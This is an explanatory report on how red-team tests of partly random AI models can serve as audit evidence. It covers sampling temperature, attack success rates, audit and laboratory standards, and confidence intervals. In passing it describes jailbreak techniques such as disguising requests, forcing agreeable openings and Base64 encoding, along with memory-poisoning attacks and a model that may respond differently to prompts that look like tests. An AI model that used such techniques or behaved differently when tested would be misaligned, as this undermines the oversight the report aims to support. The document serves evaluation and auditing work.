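# Using red-team tests of nondeterministic AI models as audit evidence

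## Red-team tests, model randomness and audit evidence

A red-team test of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a deliberate attempt to make the system behave in a way that its developer or a rule forbids. A tester might try to get a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon, or a customer-service assistant to reveal another customer's address. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people often use "red-teaming" to mean every kind of AI testing, although it is only one phase of a longer process. A regulator that requires red-teaming without defining it leaves the requirement open to interpretation.

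Every major AI laboratory publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and regulators have begun to base oversight decisions on them, as Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. But language models are partly random, so the same attack can fail on one run and succeed on the next with no change to the model or the prompt. A test result is therefore a sample of the system's behaviour, and an auditor who wants to rely on it needs to know how the tester drew the sample and what conclusions it supports.

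### How a language model picks its words

A large language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The decoder, a part of the software, then selects one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

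Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-support agent that handles a refund request and has only four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The model gives a score of 2.5 to looking up the order, 1.35 to escalating the case, 1.0 to asking a clarifying question and −1.0 to denying the request. The probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

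where z_i is the token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. At a temperature of 1.0 the four exponentials are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. They add up to about 19.13, so looking up the order gets 12.18 / 19.13, or 0.637. Other temperatures spread the same scores differently:

| Next action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
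|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely output, and a high one shifts some of it to less likely outputs. The agent denies the request less than once in a thousand draws at a temperature of 0.5 and about once in 13 at 2.0. A tester looking for wrongful denials would soon find one at 2.0 but almost always miss them at 0.5, even though the model and its scores are the same. A red-team result therefore applies only to the temperature at which the tester obtained it.

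At temperature 1.0, the decoder assigns each token a range between 0 and 1 as wide as the token's probability. Looking up the order gets the range from 0 to 0.637, escalation gets 0.637 to 0.839, and so on. The decoder then draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it, so 0.40 leads to a lookup and 0.70 to an escalation. The numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose entire sequence is determined by one starting number, the seed. With the same seed, probabilities and settings, the decoder makes the same choices again. But the seed controls only the draws, so the same seed can produce a different answer if the agent consults a live database whose contents have changed or if the provider has updated the model.

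At a temperature of zero, the software normally skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the output can still vary, because the way a server groups and processes requests can shift the scores slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, a slight shift can change which one is chosen. The model then scores a different text at the next step, and the two runs can diverge further. In an agent, which acts through other software, a few different tokens can lead to an escalation instead of an order lookup.

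### From attack prompt to success rate

A red-team test starts with a goal, such as obtaining another customer's address. The tester writes a prompt that asks for it, often disguising the request to get past the model's safety training. This kind of disguised attack is called a jailbreak. It may add an instruction to begin the answer with agreement, or encode the request in a format such as Base64. The tester sends the prompt to the target system, which consists of the model and its configuration (its standing instructions, temperature and limit on response length). A judge then decides whether the response counts as a successful attack. The judge may be a person, a simple rule that searches for certain phrases, or another AI model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the criterion, which defines the forbidden behaviour, from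 the judge, which is an often imperfect means of recognising it.

The attack success rate is the share of trials that the judge counts as successes. A trial is whatever unit the tester counts, so the rate cannot be interpreted until the tester has stated both the unit and the criterion for success. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison of two attack methods on the same model, one with a rate of 0.89 and the other with 0.31. These rates are little help in judging which attack works better, because they were measured differently. The 0.31 is a one-shot rate, based on a single response to each prompt. The 0.89 is in effect a rate within k attempts, the share of prompts on which at least one of k responses succeeds. The researchers sampled 392 responses to each prompt and counted a success if the most promising one passed the judge. At 392 attempts, a prompt with a 1 percent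 chance of success per response succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or 98 percent.

Kaur finds the same ambiguity in a developer's own report. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an earlier model, reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt, about 1.2 percent, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. One of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, and the card does not give the total number of such responses across all prompts.

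When a human expert attacks a system in a long exchange and adapts each message to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages. A second trial has to start afresh, with a different operator or seed and nothing carried over from the first. Counting each message as a trial would make the test look far more thorough than it was. When the trials are counted correctly, the rate can still change with the attack procedure, the scoring rule or the sampling, even if the model stays the same.

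### Why a rerun can give a different answer

Security testers have long relied on attacks giving the same result when repeated. Suppose a web form fails to check its input, and a crafted string makes it return the whole customer table. Sending the same string to the same version of the software will normally return the table again, so one rerun is enough to confirm the report. If the attack fails when rerun once after a repair, that is good evidence that the repair worked. Drawing on its own red-teaming experience, Microsoft (2024) noted that repeating an attack on traditional software would probably give similar results, whereas a generative AI system can return different outputs for the same input.

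If a jailbreak that worked in 3 of 10 runs has a true success rate of 30 percent, and runs are independent, a second tester who tries it once has a 70 percent chance of failing to reproduce it. The chance that every try fails is about 34 percent with three tries (0.7^3) and about 3 percent with ten. A single failed rerun therefore neither refutes the original report nor shows that the developer has fixed the fault. An attacker who tries ten times has about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

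Real models do vary in this way. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to each of four small open models 20 times, using four temperatures and five seeds. An AI judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests received different labels across the 20 runs. One request for harmful instructions drew full compliance in 8 runs, partial compliance in 9 and a refusal in 3, so a tester who had sent it once could have reported any of the three. Labels varied most for borderline material, especially requests for copyrighted text, and were almost uniform for requests about self-harm. The models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the percentages may not apply to larger ones. Some of the variation came from the judge rather than the models.

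### What makes a result audit evidence

An audit uses information that other people can check to assess a claim that a system meets a criterion, such as "the assistant must not disclose one customer's data to another". *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that are relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. Under the ISO guidelines, the criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or an organisation's own policies. Auditors compare the evidence with the criteria to reach a finding of conformity or nonconformity.

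Evidence can count against a claim as well as for it. In financial auditing, *AS 1105*, a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), expressly includes information that contradicts management's assertions as evidence. A company that hands over the red-team attacks that failed but withholds the ones that succeeded has therefore left out part of the evidence.

A red-team test log with the exact prompts, the responses, the model version, the settings and the judge's rule gives an auditor much more to check than a statement that "we attacked the assistant and it held up." Because the model's responses can vary randomly, an auditor can verify from the log that a response occurred but may not get it again by sending the same prompt. The professional rules on samples, which auditors developed well before language models, apply mainly to the conclusions they draw from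 checking the log or repeating the test.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose a company tests a customer-service assistant before launch. A tester tries 200 times to extract another customer's personal data and succeeds 3 times. Someone may use this result to support an existence claim (the assistant can leak data), a rate claim (it leaks data in about 1.5 percent of such attempts) or a conformity claim (it meets the company's data-protection requirement).

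**The existence claim** needs only one genuine case, and the 197 failed attacks do not weaken it. Language models invent plausible names and addresses, so the tester has to match the disclosed data to a real customer record. An invented address is not a leak, even if the judge counts it as one. Kaur quantifies the value of such care. If a test procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system has the fault by 1/ε, or fifty-fold when ε is 2 percent. A clean result barely changes those odds when the failure is rare. Much red-teaming aims only for this kind of "existence proof", as Chouldechova and colleagues call it, which is useful even without a failure rate.

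**The rate claim** needs a sample because it covers attacks that nobody has run. In a test where 3 of 200 attacks succeeded, the true rate could differ from the observed 1.5 percent by chance alone. If the attacks were independent trials, the standard exact method gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 4.3 percent. How the tester chose the attacks matters just as much. Red-teamers usually choose prompts because they look suspicious or risky. Auditors may choose items that way too, but under the PCAOB's standard they cannot project the results to the whole population.

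The count also doesn't show how many different prompts made up the 200 runs. If the tester sent 200 different prompts once each, three of them produced a leak. If the tester sent 20 prompts ten times each, all three leaks could have come from one jailbreak prompt that worked in 3 of its 10 runs, while the other 19 prompts never worked. The leak rate is 1.5 percent in both tests, but the second gives much less information about how the assistant would respond to a new prompt.

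**The conformity claim** needs a threshold and a decision rule as well as the sample. Suppose the company tolerates leaks in at most 2 percent of attacks of this kind. If the rule only requires the observed rate to be below the threshold, the assistant passes at 1.5 percent. If the whole confidence interval must be below the threshold, the assistant does not pass, because the interval reaches 4.3 percent. If the requirement is instead that the assistant must never disclose another customer's data, a single genuine leak establishes nonconformity, whatever the rate. Even if there had been no leaks, 200 attacks could not have established that the assistant never leaks.

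Statistics cannot determine the 2 percent threshold, because it depends on how much harm a leak does and who bears it. Nor can they determine how much certainty to demand. Kaur derives that from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. A regulator who considers the release a hundred times worse, and who starts from even odds, should want a result that shifts the odds a hundredfold towards safety. The company has to fix both the threshold and the required certainty before the test, because once it has seen the 1.5 percent, it can choose them so that the assistant passes.

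## How auditors and testing laboratories accept evidence from samples

Financial auditors give opinions on a company's accounts after checking a small part of the underlying transactions. Laboratories pass or fail products using instruments whose readings vary slightly each time. Both professions have written rules on how much uncertainty they may accept. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, justifies accepting some uncertainty by weighing the cost of checking everything against the harm of a wrong conclusion. If the harm is too great, the auditor must examine all the data. A red-team tester cannot do this, because a language model can receive an unlimited number of prompts and can answer each in many ways.

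Audits of management systems also rely on samples. ISO's 2025 draft of its auditing guidelines kept the 2018 wording on sampling, which says that evidence should generally come from samples because an audit has limited time and resources, and that the way auditors sample affects how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The final edition appeared in May 2026, and its main changes concern remote auditing. One aim of ISO's principles is that auditors who work independently should reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. Auditors can meet that aim even with a random system, because two of them may get different responses to the same prompt and still agree that the leak rate is below 5 percent.

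### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

The international standard on audit evidence, ISA 500, requires auditors to obtain "sufficient appropriate audit evidence", and the PCAOB uses the same phrase. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, which consists of relevance and reliability. The PCAOB expects more evidence where the risk is higher and less corroboration where the evidence is better, but more evidence of the same kind cannot make up for poor quality. For example, if an AI judge misses half of all leaks, its scores will understate the leak rate whether it scores ten thousand responses or twenty thousand.

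Relevance is the connection between a test and the claim it is meant to support. For example, an auditor cannot find a company's unrecorded debts by sampling its recorded ones. A red-team reviewer has the same problem when looking for leaks only in conversations that a safety filter has flagged, because the leaks that matter most are the ones the filter missed. Timing and level of detail also affect relevance. An average leak rate across all languages is weak evidence of the rate for Spanish-speaking users.

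Under the PCAOB's rules, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. By that ranking, attacks that the auditor runs on the system are more reliable evidence than a developer's summary of its own attacks.

A developer may also hire an outside red team and give the team's log to the auditor. The PCAOB has a rule for electronic information that a company receives from an outside source and passes to its auditor. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then either test whether the company changed it or test the company's controls over it. This is demanding even in finance. A few months before the rule took effect, the Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for US audit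 firms, reported that some of its members worried about being able to comply (CAQ, 2025). The rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

In August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) proposed a new version of ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence. The new version would define audit evidence in a way that suits digital records and set stricter requirements for judging relevance and reliability. The board is taking comments until 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2026), and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets the final quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text.

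### Reasonable and limited assurance

A company can ask an accountancy firm for an assurance engagement under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) on something other than its past financial results, such as a claim about an AI system. Engagement risk is the risk that the firm expresses an inappropriate conclusion when the claim is materially wrong. The two levels of assurance differ in how far the firm reduces this risk.

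In a *reasonable assurance* engagement, the practitioner reduces the risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the assistant's leak rate under the stated attacks is below 5 percent". In a *limited assurance* engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and typically gives a negatively worded conclusion, such as "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the leak rate is 5 percent or more". The work must still be enough to raise the reader's confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount.

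A red-team tester who tried ten weak attacks could truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention, so this negative wording means little unless the reader also knows what the tester did. The IAASB does not define either level of assurance as a fixed percentage, and a 95 percent confidence level does not by itself amount to reasonable assurance. If practitioners cannot obtain the promised level and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, they must decline to give a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw.

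ISAE 3000 also distinguishes two kinds of engagement. In an attestation engagement, the developer measures the leak rate and the practitioner checks the result, while in a direct engagement the practitioner measures the rate. The IAASB is still deciding how far to address subjects like this. According to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board discussed adding AI and cybersecurity assurance to the technology matters it monitors at its June 2026 meeting.

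### Sampling risk and the tolerable rate

ISA 530 is the international standard on audit sampling. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, publishes it for local use as *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022). It defines sampling risk as the risk that a conclusion drawn from a sample differs from the one the auditor would have reached by applying the same audit procedure to the whole population. An auditor may wrongly conclude that a faulty internal control works, or that a sound one is faulty. Auditors worry mainly about the first error because it can lead to a wrong opinion, while the second usually leads only to extra work.

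Non-sampling risk is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any reason other than sampling. Examples include an unsuitable test, an auditor who sees an error but doesn't recognise it, and an AI judge that misses a leak. A larger sample reduces sampling risk but not non-sampling risk.

Much audit sampling concerns controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors. If a company requires a manager to approve every payment, for example, a payment without approval is a deviation. An AI model's training to refuse harmful requests resembles a control, and a successful attack resembles a deviation. When designing the sample, the auditor sets a tolerable rate, which is the highest deviation rate they will accept. The PCAOB suggests that 5 percent or less might be reasonable when the auditor relies heavily on the control and on this one test of it, and 10 percent or more when other tests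 support the conclusion.

IAASA's text also covers the awkward cases that arise once testing begins, and several have close equivalents in red-teaming:

- If the paperwork for a selected item is missing and no other check is possible, the auditor counts the item as a deviation. A red-team tester who loses the response to an attack would therefore count it as a success for the attacker.
- An auditor may treat a deviation as an unrepresentative anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after extra work has given a high degree of certainty. A developer could not dismiss a working jailbreak as a fluke just because it failed on the next run.
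- If many deviations share a feature, such as a location or a type of transaction, the auditor may decide to find all the items with that feature and test them as well. Three leaks that all came from Base64-encoded prompts would call for more Base64 prompts.

### Why 59 items are enough

Suppose a company paid 20,000 invoices last year and required a manager's approval for each. The auditor sets a tolerable rate of 5 percent and wants 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher. If exactly 5 percent of the invoices lack approval, a randomly drawn invoice has it with probability 0.95, and n of them all have it with probability

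0.95^n

If the control fails at the tolerable rate of 5 percent, the probability of a clean sample is 0.051 for 58 invoices and 0.049 for 59. The smallest sample that brings this probability below 5 percent is therefore 59. A higher failure rate would make a clean sample even less likely. An auditor who checks 59 invoices and finds no missing approval can therefore conclude, at 95 percent confidence, that the deviation rate is below 5 percent. The calculation would be the same for 200,000 invoices, because the size of a large population has almost no effect on the sample needed.

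The PCAOB gives a nearly identical example. An auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of the true deviation rate exceeding a tolerable rate of 5 percent is acceptably low, but two or more deviations may lead to the opposite conclusion. This is sensible because a control with a true deviation rate of 5 percent would produce two or fewer deviations in 60 items about 42 percent of the time.

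A sample of 59 protects well against a bad control but often fails a good one. If only 1 percent of invoices lack approval, 45 percent of such samples will still contain at least one of them. Auditors who expect a few deviations therefore plan a larger sample and allow for some. The same arithmetic gives these sample sizes:

| Tolerable rate | No deviations, 90% confidence | No deviations, 95% confidence | One deviation, 95% confidence |
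|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 473 |

Extending a sample after finding a deviation raises the risk of wrongly accepting a control, because the control gets a second chance to pass. Suppose an auditor plans to test 59 items, finds one deviation, then tests another 34 and treats the total as a planned sample of 93. If the true deviation rate is 5 percent, the first sample is clean 4.85 percent of the time, and one deviation followed by 34 clean items happens another 2.63 percent of the time. The risk of wrongly accepting the control is therefore about 7.5 percent, rather than the planned 5 percent.

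A two-stage plan avoids the problem by allowing for the second sample from the start. Under the plans in ISO (2022), the auditor accepts after the first sample if it contains no nonconforming items and rejects if the number reaches a fixed limit. If the number falls in between, the auditor takes a second sample and accepts only if the combined total stays within another fixed limit. ISO intends such plans for internal controls and accounting entries as well as manufactured products. A red-team tester who keeps adding runs until the success rate looks acceptable also gives the system extra chances, but without a plan that accounts for them.

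Auditors may also use non-statistical sampling, where they choose the items and the sample size by judgement. The PCAOB still expects a properly designed non-statistical sample to be about as large as an efficient statistical one, or larger.

### Decision rules in testing laboratories

Laboratories face a similar problem when a measurement falls close to a legal limit. Suppose the law allows at most 10 micrograms of lead per litre of drinking water, and a laboratory measures 9.5 with an uncertainty of plus or minus 1.0 at about 95 percent confidence. The true value could still be above the limit.

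ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory that declares a pass or a fail to document its decision rule, which states how it takes measurement uncertainty into account. The laboratory must consider the rule's risks of false acceptance and false rejection, and must agree the rule with the customer unless the specification already contains one.

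The simplest rule compares the reading with the limit of 10, so the water passes at 9.5. A guarded rule sets a stricter limit for the reading than for the water. JCGM 106, a guide from an international committee on measurement, calls the distance between the two limits a guard band. If the guard band equals the uncertainty of 1.0, the reading has to be 9.0 or lower, so the water fails. According to ILAC-G8, the guidance from the international body for laboratory accreditation, a product that just passes under the simple rule can have a 50 percent chance of truly exceeding the limit. With a guard band as wide as the uncertainty, the chance is at most about 2.5 percent.

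An auditor can apply the same rules to an attack success rate, although the uncertainty comes from sampling instead of an instrument. Suppose the tolerable rate is 5 percent and 9 of 300 independent attacks succeed. The measured rate is 3 percent, so the system passes under a simple rule. A guarded rule might require the one-sided 95 percent upper bound, the highest true rate reasonably compatible with the result, to be below 5 percent. The exact bound for 9 successes is about 5.2 percent, so the system fails under this rule. It would have passed with 8 successes, for which the bound is about 4.8 percent, so the guarded rule in effect lowers the pass mark for 300 attacks from 5 percent to 2.7 percent.

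The choice of rule determines whether the public or the developer bears more of the risk of error. In a test of 300 attacks, a system with a true rate of 6 percent has about a 28 percent chance of passing the simple rule but less than a 1 percent chance of passing the guarded one. The guarded rule protects the public better, but it also fails a system with an acceptable true rate of 3 percent about 55 percent of the time. The developer can reduce that risk by paying for a longer test. If 30 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the measured rate is again 3 percent, but the upper bound falls to about 4 percent and the system passes.

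Laboratories can sometimes report a borderline result as something other than a simple pass or fail. ILAC-G8 also describes a scheme with four outcomes, in which a reading inside the guard band but below the limit is a "conditional pass". Nine successes in 300 would fall into that category. A regulator could then ask for more trials, which is more informative than approving or rejecting the system because of one success more or less.

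### Where the comparison with financial audit breaks down

The calculation for 59 invoices depends on a random draw from a known population. The auditor can obtain a list of the year's invoices, check that it is complete and have a computer choose from it at random. Nobody has a list of all possible attacks on a language model, so a tester cannot give every attack a chance of selection. The number of attacks would not matter much in itself, because the sample size needed barely changes with population size once the population is large.

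A tester cannot project results to a whole population of attacks from hand-picked attacks or from whatever attacks come to the team's mind. Auditors call the second method haphazard selection, and IAASA's text rules it out for statistical sampling even when the auditor tries to avoid bias. Attacks that one person writes in a row also tend to resemble one another. For the same reason, auditors rarely draw conclusions about a whole population from a block of consecutive items.

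An invoice looks the same to every auditor who checks it, but a model's responses vary between runs. The tester therefore has to define each sampled item as one response to one attack under stated settings.

Unlike last year's invoices, a model can change the day after it is tested, because its developer can update it. Auditors face a similar problem when they watch staff carry out a process. The PCAOB treats such observation as evidence only about the moment when it takes place, and notes that people may work differently when watched. A red-team result likewise covers only the version that the tester attacked, and it may mislead if that version responds differently to prompts that look like tests. For controls that operate all year, the PCAOB says auditors should ideally select items from the entire period. A tester could similarly draw new attacks each month and run them on the version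 then in service.

A tolerable rate of 5 percent might be far too high for an AI system, even with perfect sampling. Deviations from a control are normally more frequent than the errors they cause in the accounts, because a payment made without a manager's approval may still be genuine. But a successful attack that reveals a customer's address has already caused harm.

Financial auditors also rarely rely on a single sample. *AS 2315* includes a simple model of how the different kinds of evidence combine:

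TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

AR is the auditor's acceptable overall risk of missing a material error. IR is the inherent risk that such an error arises, CR the risk that the company's controls miss it, AP the risk that the auditor's other procedures miss it, and TD the acceptable risk that the sample misses it. With AR at 5 percent, IR at 100 percent, CR at 50 percent and AP at 30 percent, TD is 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33 percent. The auditor can accept a one-in-three chance that the sample misses a material error because the controls and the other procedures would probably catch it. Without them, CR and AP would both be 100 percent, and the sample alone would have to reduce the risk to 5 percent. A regulator whose only evidence is a red-team test is in that position. The PCAOB warns auditors that risk levels from other fields may not suit an audit, and auditors' risk levels may likewise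 not suit AI testing.

Financial auditors also deal with people who hide things, so the presence of an adversary only partly distinguishes red-team testing from auditing. When auditors discover fraud, they ordinarily have to consider wider implications than they would for an honest mistake. They also examine every item for which they cannot justify any sampling risk, and sample only from the rest. A red team could do the same by running every known attack that would cause severe harm, with repeated trials of each, and drawing a random sample of the milder ones.

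### Defining the attacks as a population

A tester can answer the objection about random selection by building a population of attacks to draw from. Suppose a company lists 40 kinds of personal data that an attacker might want, 25 jailbreak templates (ready-made disguises for a request) and 5 languages, which combine into 5,000 attacks. The tester draws 300 of these at random and sends each one once to a fixed version of the assistant at a temperature of 1.0. Every attack in the population has a known chance of selection, and each response is a fresh draw from the model. The auditor can therefore apply the usual sampling arithmetic and use a suitable decision rule to convert the number of successful attacks into a pass or a fail.

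The conclusion covers only single-message attacks built from those templates, in those languages, against that version at that temperature. It does not cover templates invented later or long conversations in which the attacker adapts to each reply, so it does not show that the assistant is safe from attack in general. Auditors accept the same restriction when they divide a population into groups, or strata, and sample only one of them. According to IAASA's text, the results then apply only to that group, and the auditor needs other evidence about the rest.

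The average success rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose one of the 25 templates works half the time and the other 24 never work. The true success rate is then 2 percent, and the assistant has about an 85 percent chance of passing the guarded rule with 300 attacks and a 5 percent limit. But attackers do not draw templates at random. Once they find the one that works, they will use it every time and succeed in half of their attempts.

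The auditors' practice of looking for a common feature offers some protection here. The test would produce about six successes on average, all from the same template. An auditor who noticed this could test that template separately and find the 50 percent rate. A reader who saw only the overall 2 percent rate would have no reason to run that separate test.

The measured rate therefore depends heavily on who defines the population. A developer who writes the list of templates can fill it with old jailbreaks that the model already resists, and a random sample from that list will then show a low rate of successful attacks. A regulator or customer relying on the result has more reason to include difficult attacks. They can also keep the selected prompts secret until the developer has frozen the version to be tested, so that the developer cannot train the model on them.

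## Confidence intervals for an attack success rate

A tester who draws attacks at random from a defined list will still get a slightly different success rate each time. A confidence interval is a range calculated from one test, by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95 percent. The 95 percent describes the method, but people often take it for the probability that the true rate lies in the range they have just obtained. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against this misreading.

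### The binomial model and the normal approximation

Suppose 70 of 100 attacks on an assistant succeed. The binomial model treats each attack as an independent trial with the same probability p of success. The probability of exactly k successes in n trials is then

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The assumption of a single success probability p holds even when attacks differ in strength, as long as the tester draws each attack at random from a large population and sends it once. In that case, p is the average success rate over the population. The assumption fails when the tester sends the same prompt several times.

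Most published error bars on language-model tests rely on the normal approximation, which replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve. With p̂ for the observed rate, the 95 percent interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

For 70 successes in 100, this gives 61.0 to 79.0 percent, which is reasonable. For the 3 leaks in 200 attacks discussed earlier, it gives −0.2 to 3.2 percent, which includes impossible negative rates.

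The negative limit results from two faults in the formula. It approximates the binomial distribution with a symmetric bell curve, but the binomial is lopsided when the true rate is near 0 or 1. It also estimates the spread from the observed rate, so a test that happens to produce too few successes also produces too narrow an interval. If the true rate is 1 percent, a test of 100 attacks has a 37 percent chance of producing no successes, and the formula then gives an interval of zero width at zero. Over repeated tests of this kind, the "95 percent" interval contains the true rate only about 63 percent of the time.

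The intervals miss the true rate less often when results are averaged over all possible true rates, but still too often. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 test results, each with a known true rate and 3 to 100 questions. Even at 100 questions, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also did poorly.

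### Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals

The Wilson interval calculates the spread separately for each candidate value of p. A candidate stays in the interval if the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of it:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With z for 1.96, solving this for p gives

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = [z / (1 + z²/n)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

For 70 successes in 100 attacks, the interval runs from 60.4 to 78.1 percent, with its centre at 69.3 percent and a half-width of 8.8 points. The centre is slightly closer to 50 percent than the observed rate is, and this shift is much larger in small samples. Halving the width takes about four times as many attacks. At the same success rate, 280 successes in 400 attacks give an interval of 65.3 to 74.3 percent.

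Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson interval exact because it uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the true success rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one would have a 2.5 percent chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which a result at least as low would have a 2.5 percent chance. For 70 successes in 100 attempts, the limits are 60.0 and 78.8 percent.

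| Successes | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 61.0% to 79.0% | 60.4% to 78.1% | 60.0% to 78.8% |
| 3 of 200 | −0.2% to 3.2% | 0.5% to 4.3% | 0.3% to 4.3% |
| 1 of 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |

Specialists disagree on whether to report the Clopper-Pearson (exact) interval or the Wilson interval. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95 percent coverage whatever the true rate is, but its coverage is usually higher than that, so its intervals are wider than necessary. Wilson's coverage is close to 95 percent on average but can fall below it at particular rates. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval, while Kaur asks developers to publish the exact interval. The exact interval seems safer for a pass-or-fail decision, because a regulator can then state a maximum risk of wrongly passing a system. Wilson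 is adequate for describing a rate.

The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior distribution for the rate and updates it with the results. If the tester initially treats all rates as equally likely, 70 successes in 100 attempts give almost the same interval as the Wilson method. With the Bayesian interval, the tester can correctly say that the rate lies inside with 95 percent probability. However, a developer and a regulator may disagree on the prior.

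All of these intervals cover sampling error only, and not errors by the judge.

### Several responses to the same prompt

Testers often sample several responses to each prompt, but those responses are not independent trials. A prompt that has worked once is more likely to work on the next attempt than an untried prompt is. Results are also correlated among prompts built from the same jailbreak template and among paraphrases of a single request.

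Statisticians call such a group a cluster. The intra-cluster correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are. At ρ = 0, one response gives no information about the next. At ρ = 1, all responses to a prompt succeed or all fail. With m responses per prompt, the variance of the overall rate grows by the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. For 100 prompts with 5 responses each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 500 responses carry as much information as about 167 independent trials. If 350 of the 500 succeed, a Wilson interval that treats all the responses as independent is 65.8 to 73.9 percent. Using the effective sample size of 167 widens the interval to about 62.7 to 76.4 percent.

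Sampling more responses per prompt soon adds little precision. With 100 prompts and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between responses to the same prompt, the effective sample size can never exceed 200, even with thousands of responses per prompt. Sending 500 unrelated prompts once each would give an effective sample size of 500.

Even a weak correlation within clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the clusters are large. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4, which reduces the effective sample size to about 29 percent of the nominal one.

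The simple formula also assumes clusters of equal size. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false information in an AI agent's memory, had nine test configurations with 30, 30, 30, 28, 14, 4, 3, 1 and 1 usable cases. An early draft used the average, 15.67, for m. The correct m is 26.29, the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes, because most cases belong to the large clusters. At ρ = 0.5, the 141 cases are equivalent to about 10 independent trials, rather than the 17 implied by the average. The sample size was planned for intervals based on individual trials, and the paper acknowledges that it was too small for intervals based on clusters.

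### The unit problem in the Claude 2 model card

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 leaves out a unit, which limits what a reader can calculate from it. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts were flagged. If the prompts count as independent trials, the exact 95 percent interval for the share flagged is 0.33 to 3.09 percent, by Kaur's calculation.

No such interval can be calculated for the rate per response. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of the five sampled responses was harmful, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses. The observed rate is then between 0.24 and 1.22 percent of the 1,640 responses, even before allowing for sampling error. An auditor would also need the results for each prompt to estimate ρ. A table showing how many of the five responses to each of the 328 prompts were harmful would have let an auditor calculate the observed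 rate and estimate ρ.

### Models that let prompts differ

The design effect widens an interval but requires a value for ρ. Kaur also warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which is defined for a whole number of independent trials. It is better to model the differences between prompts directly.

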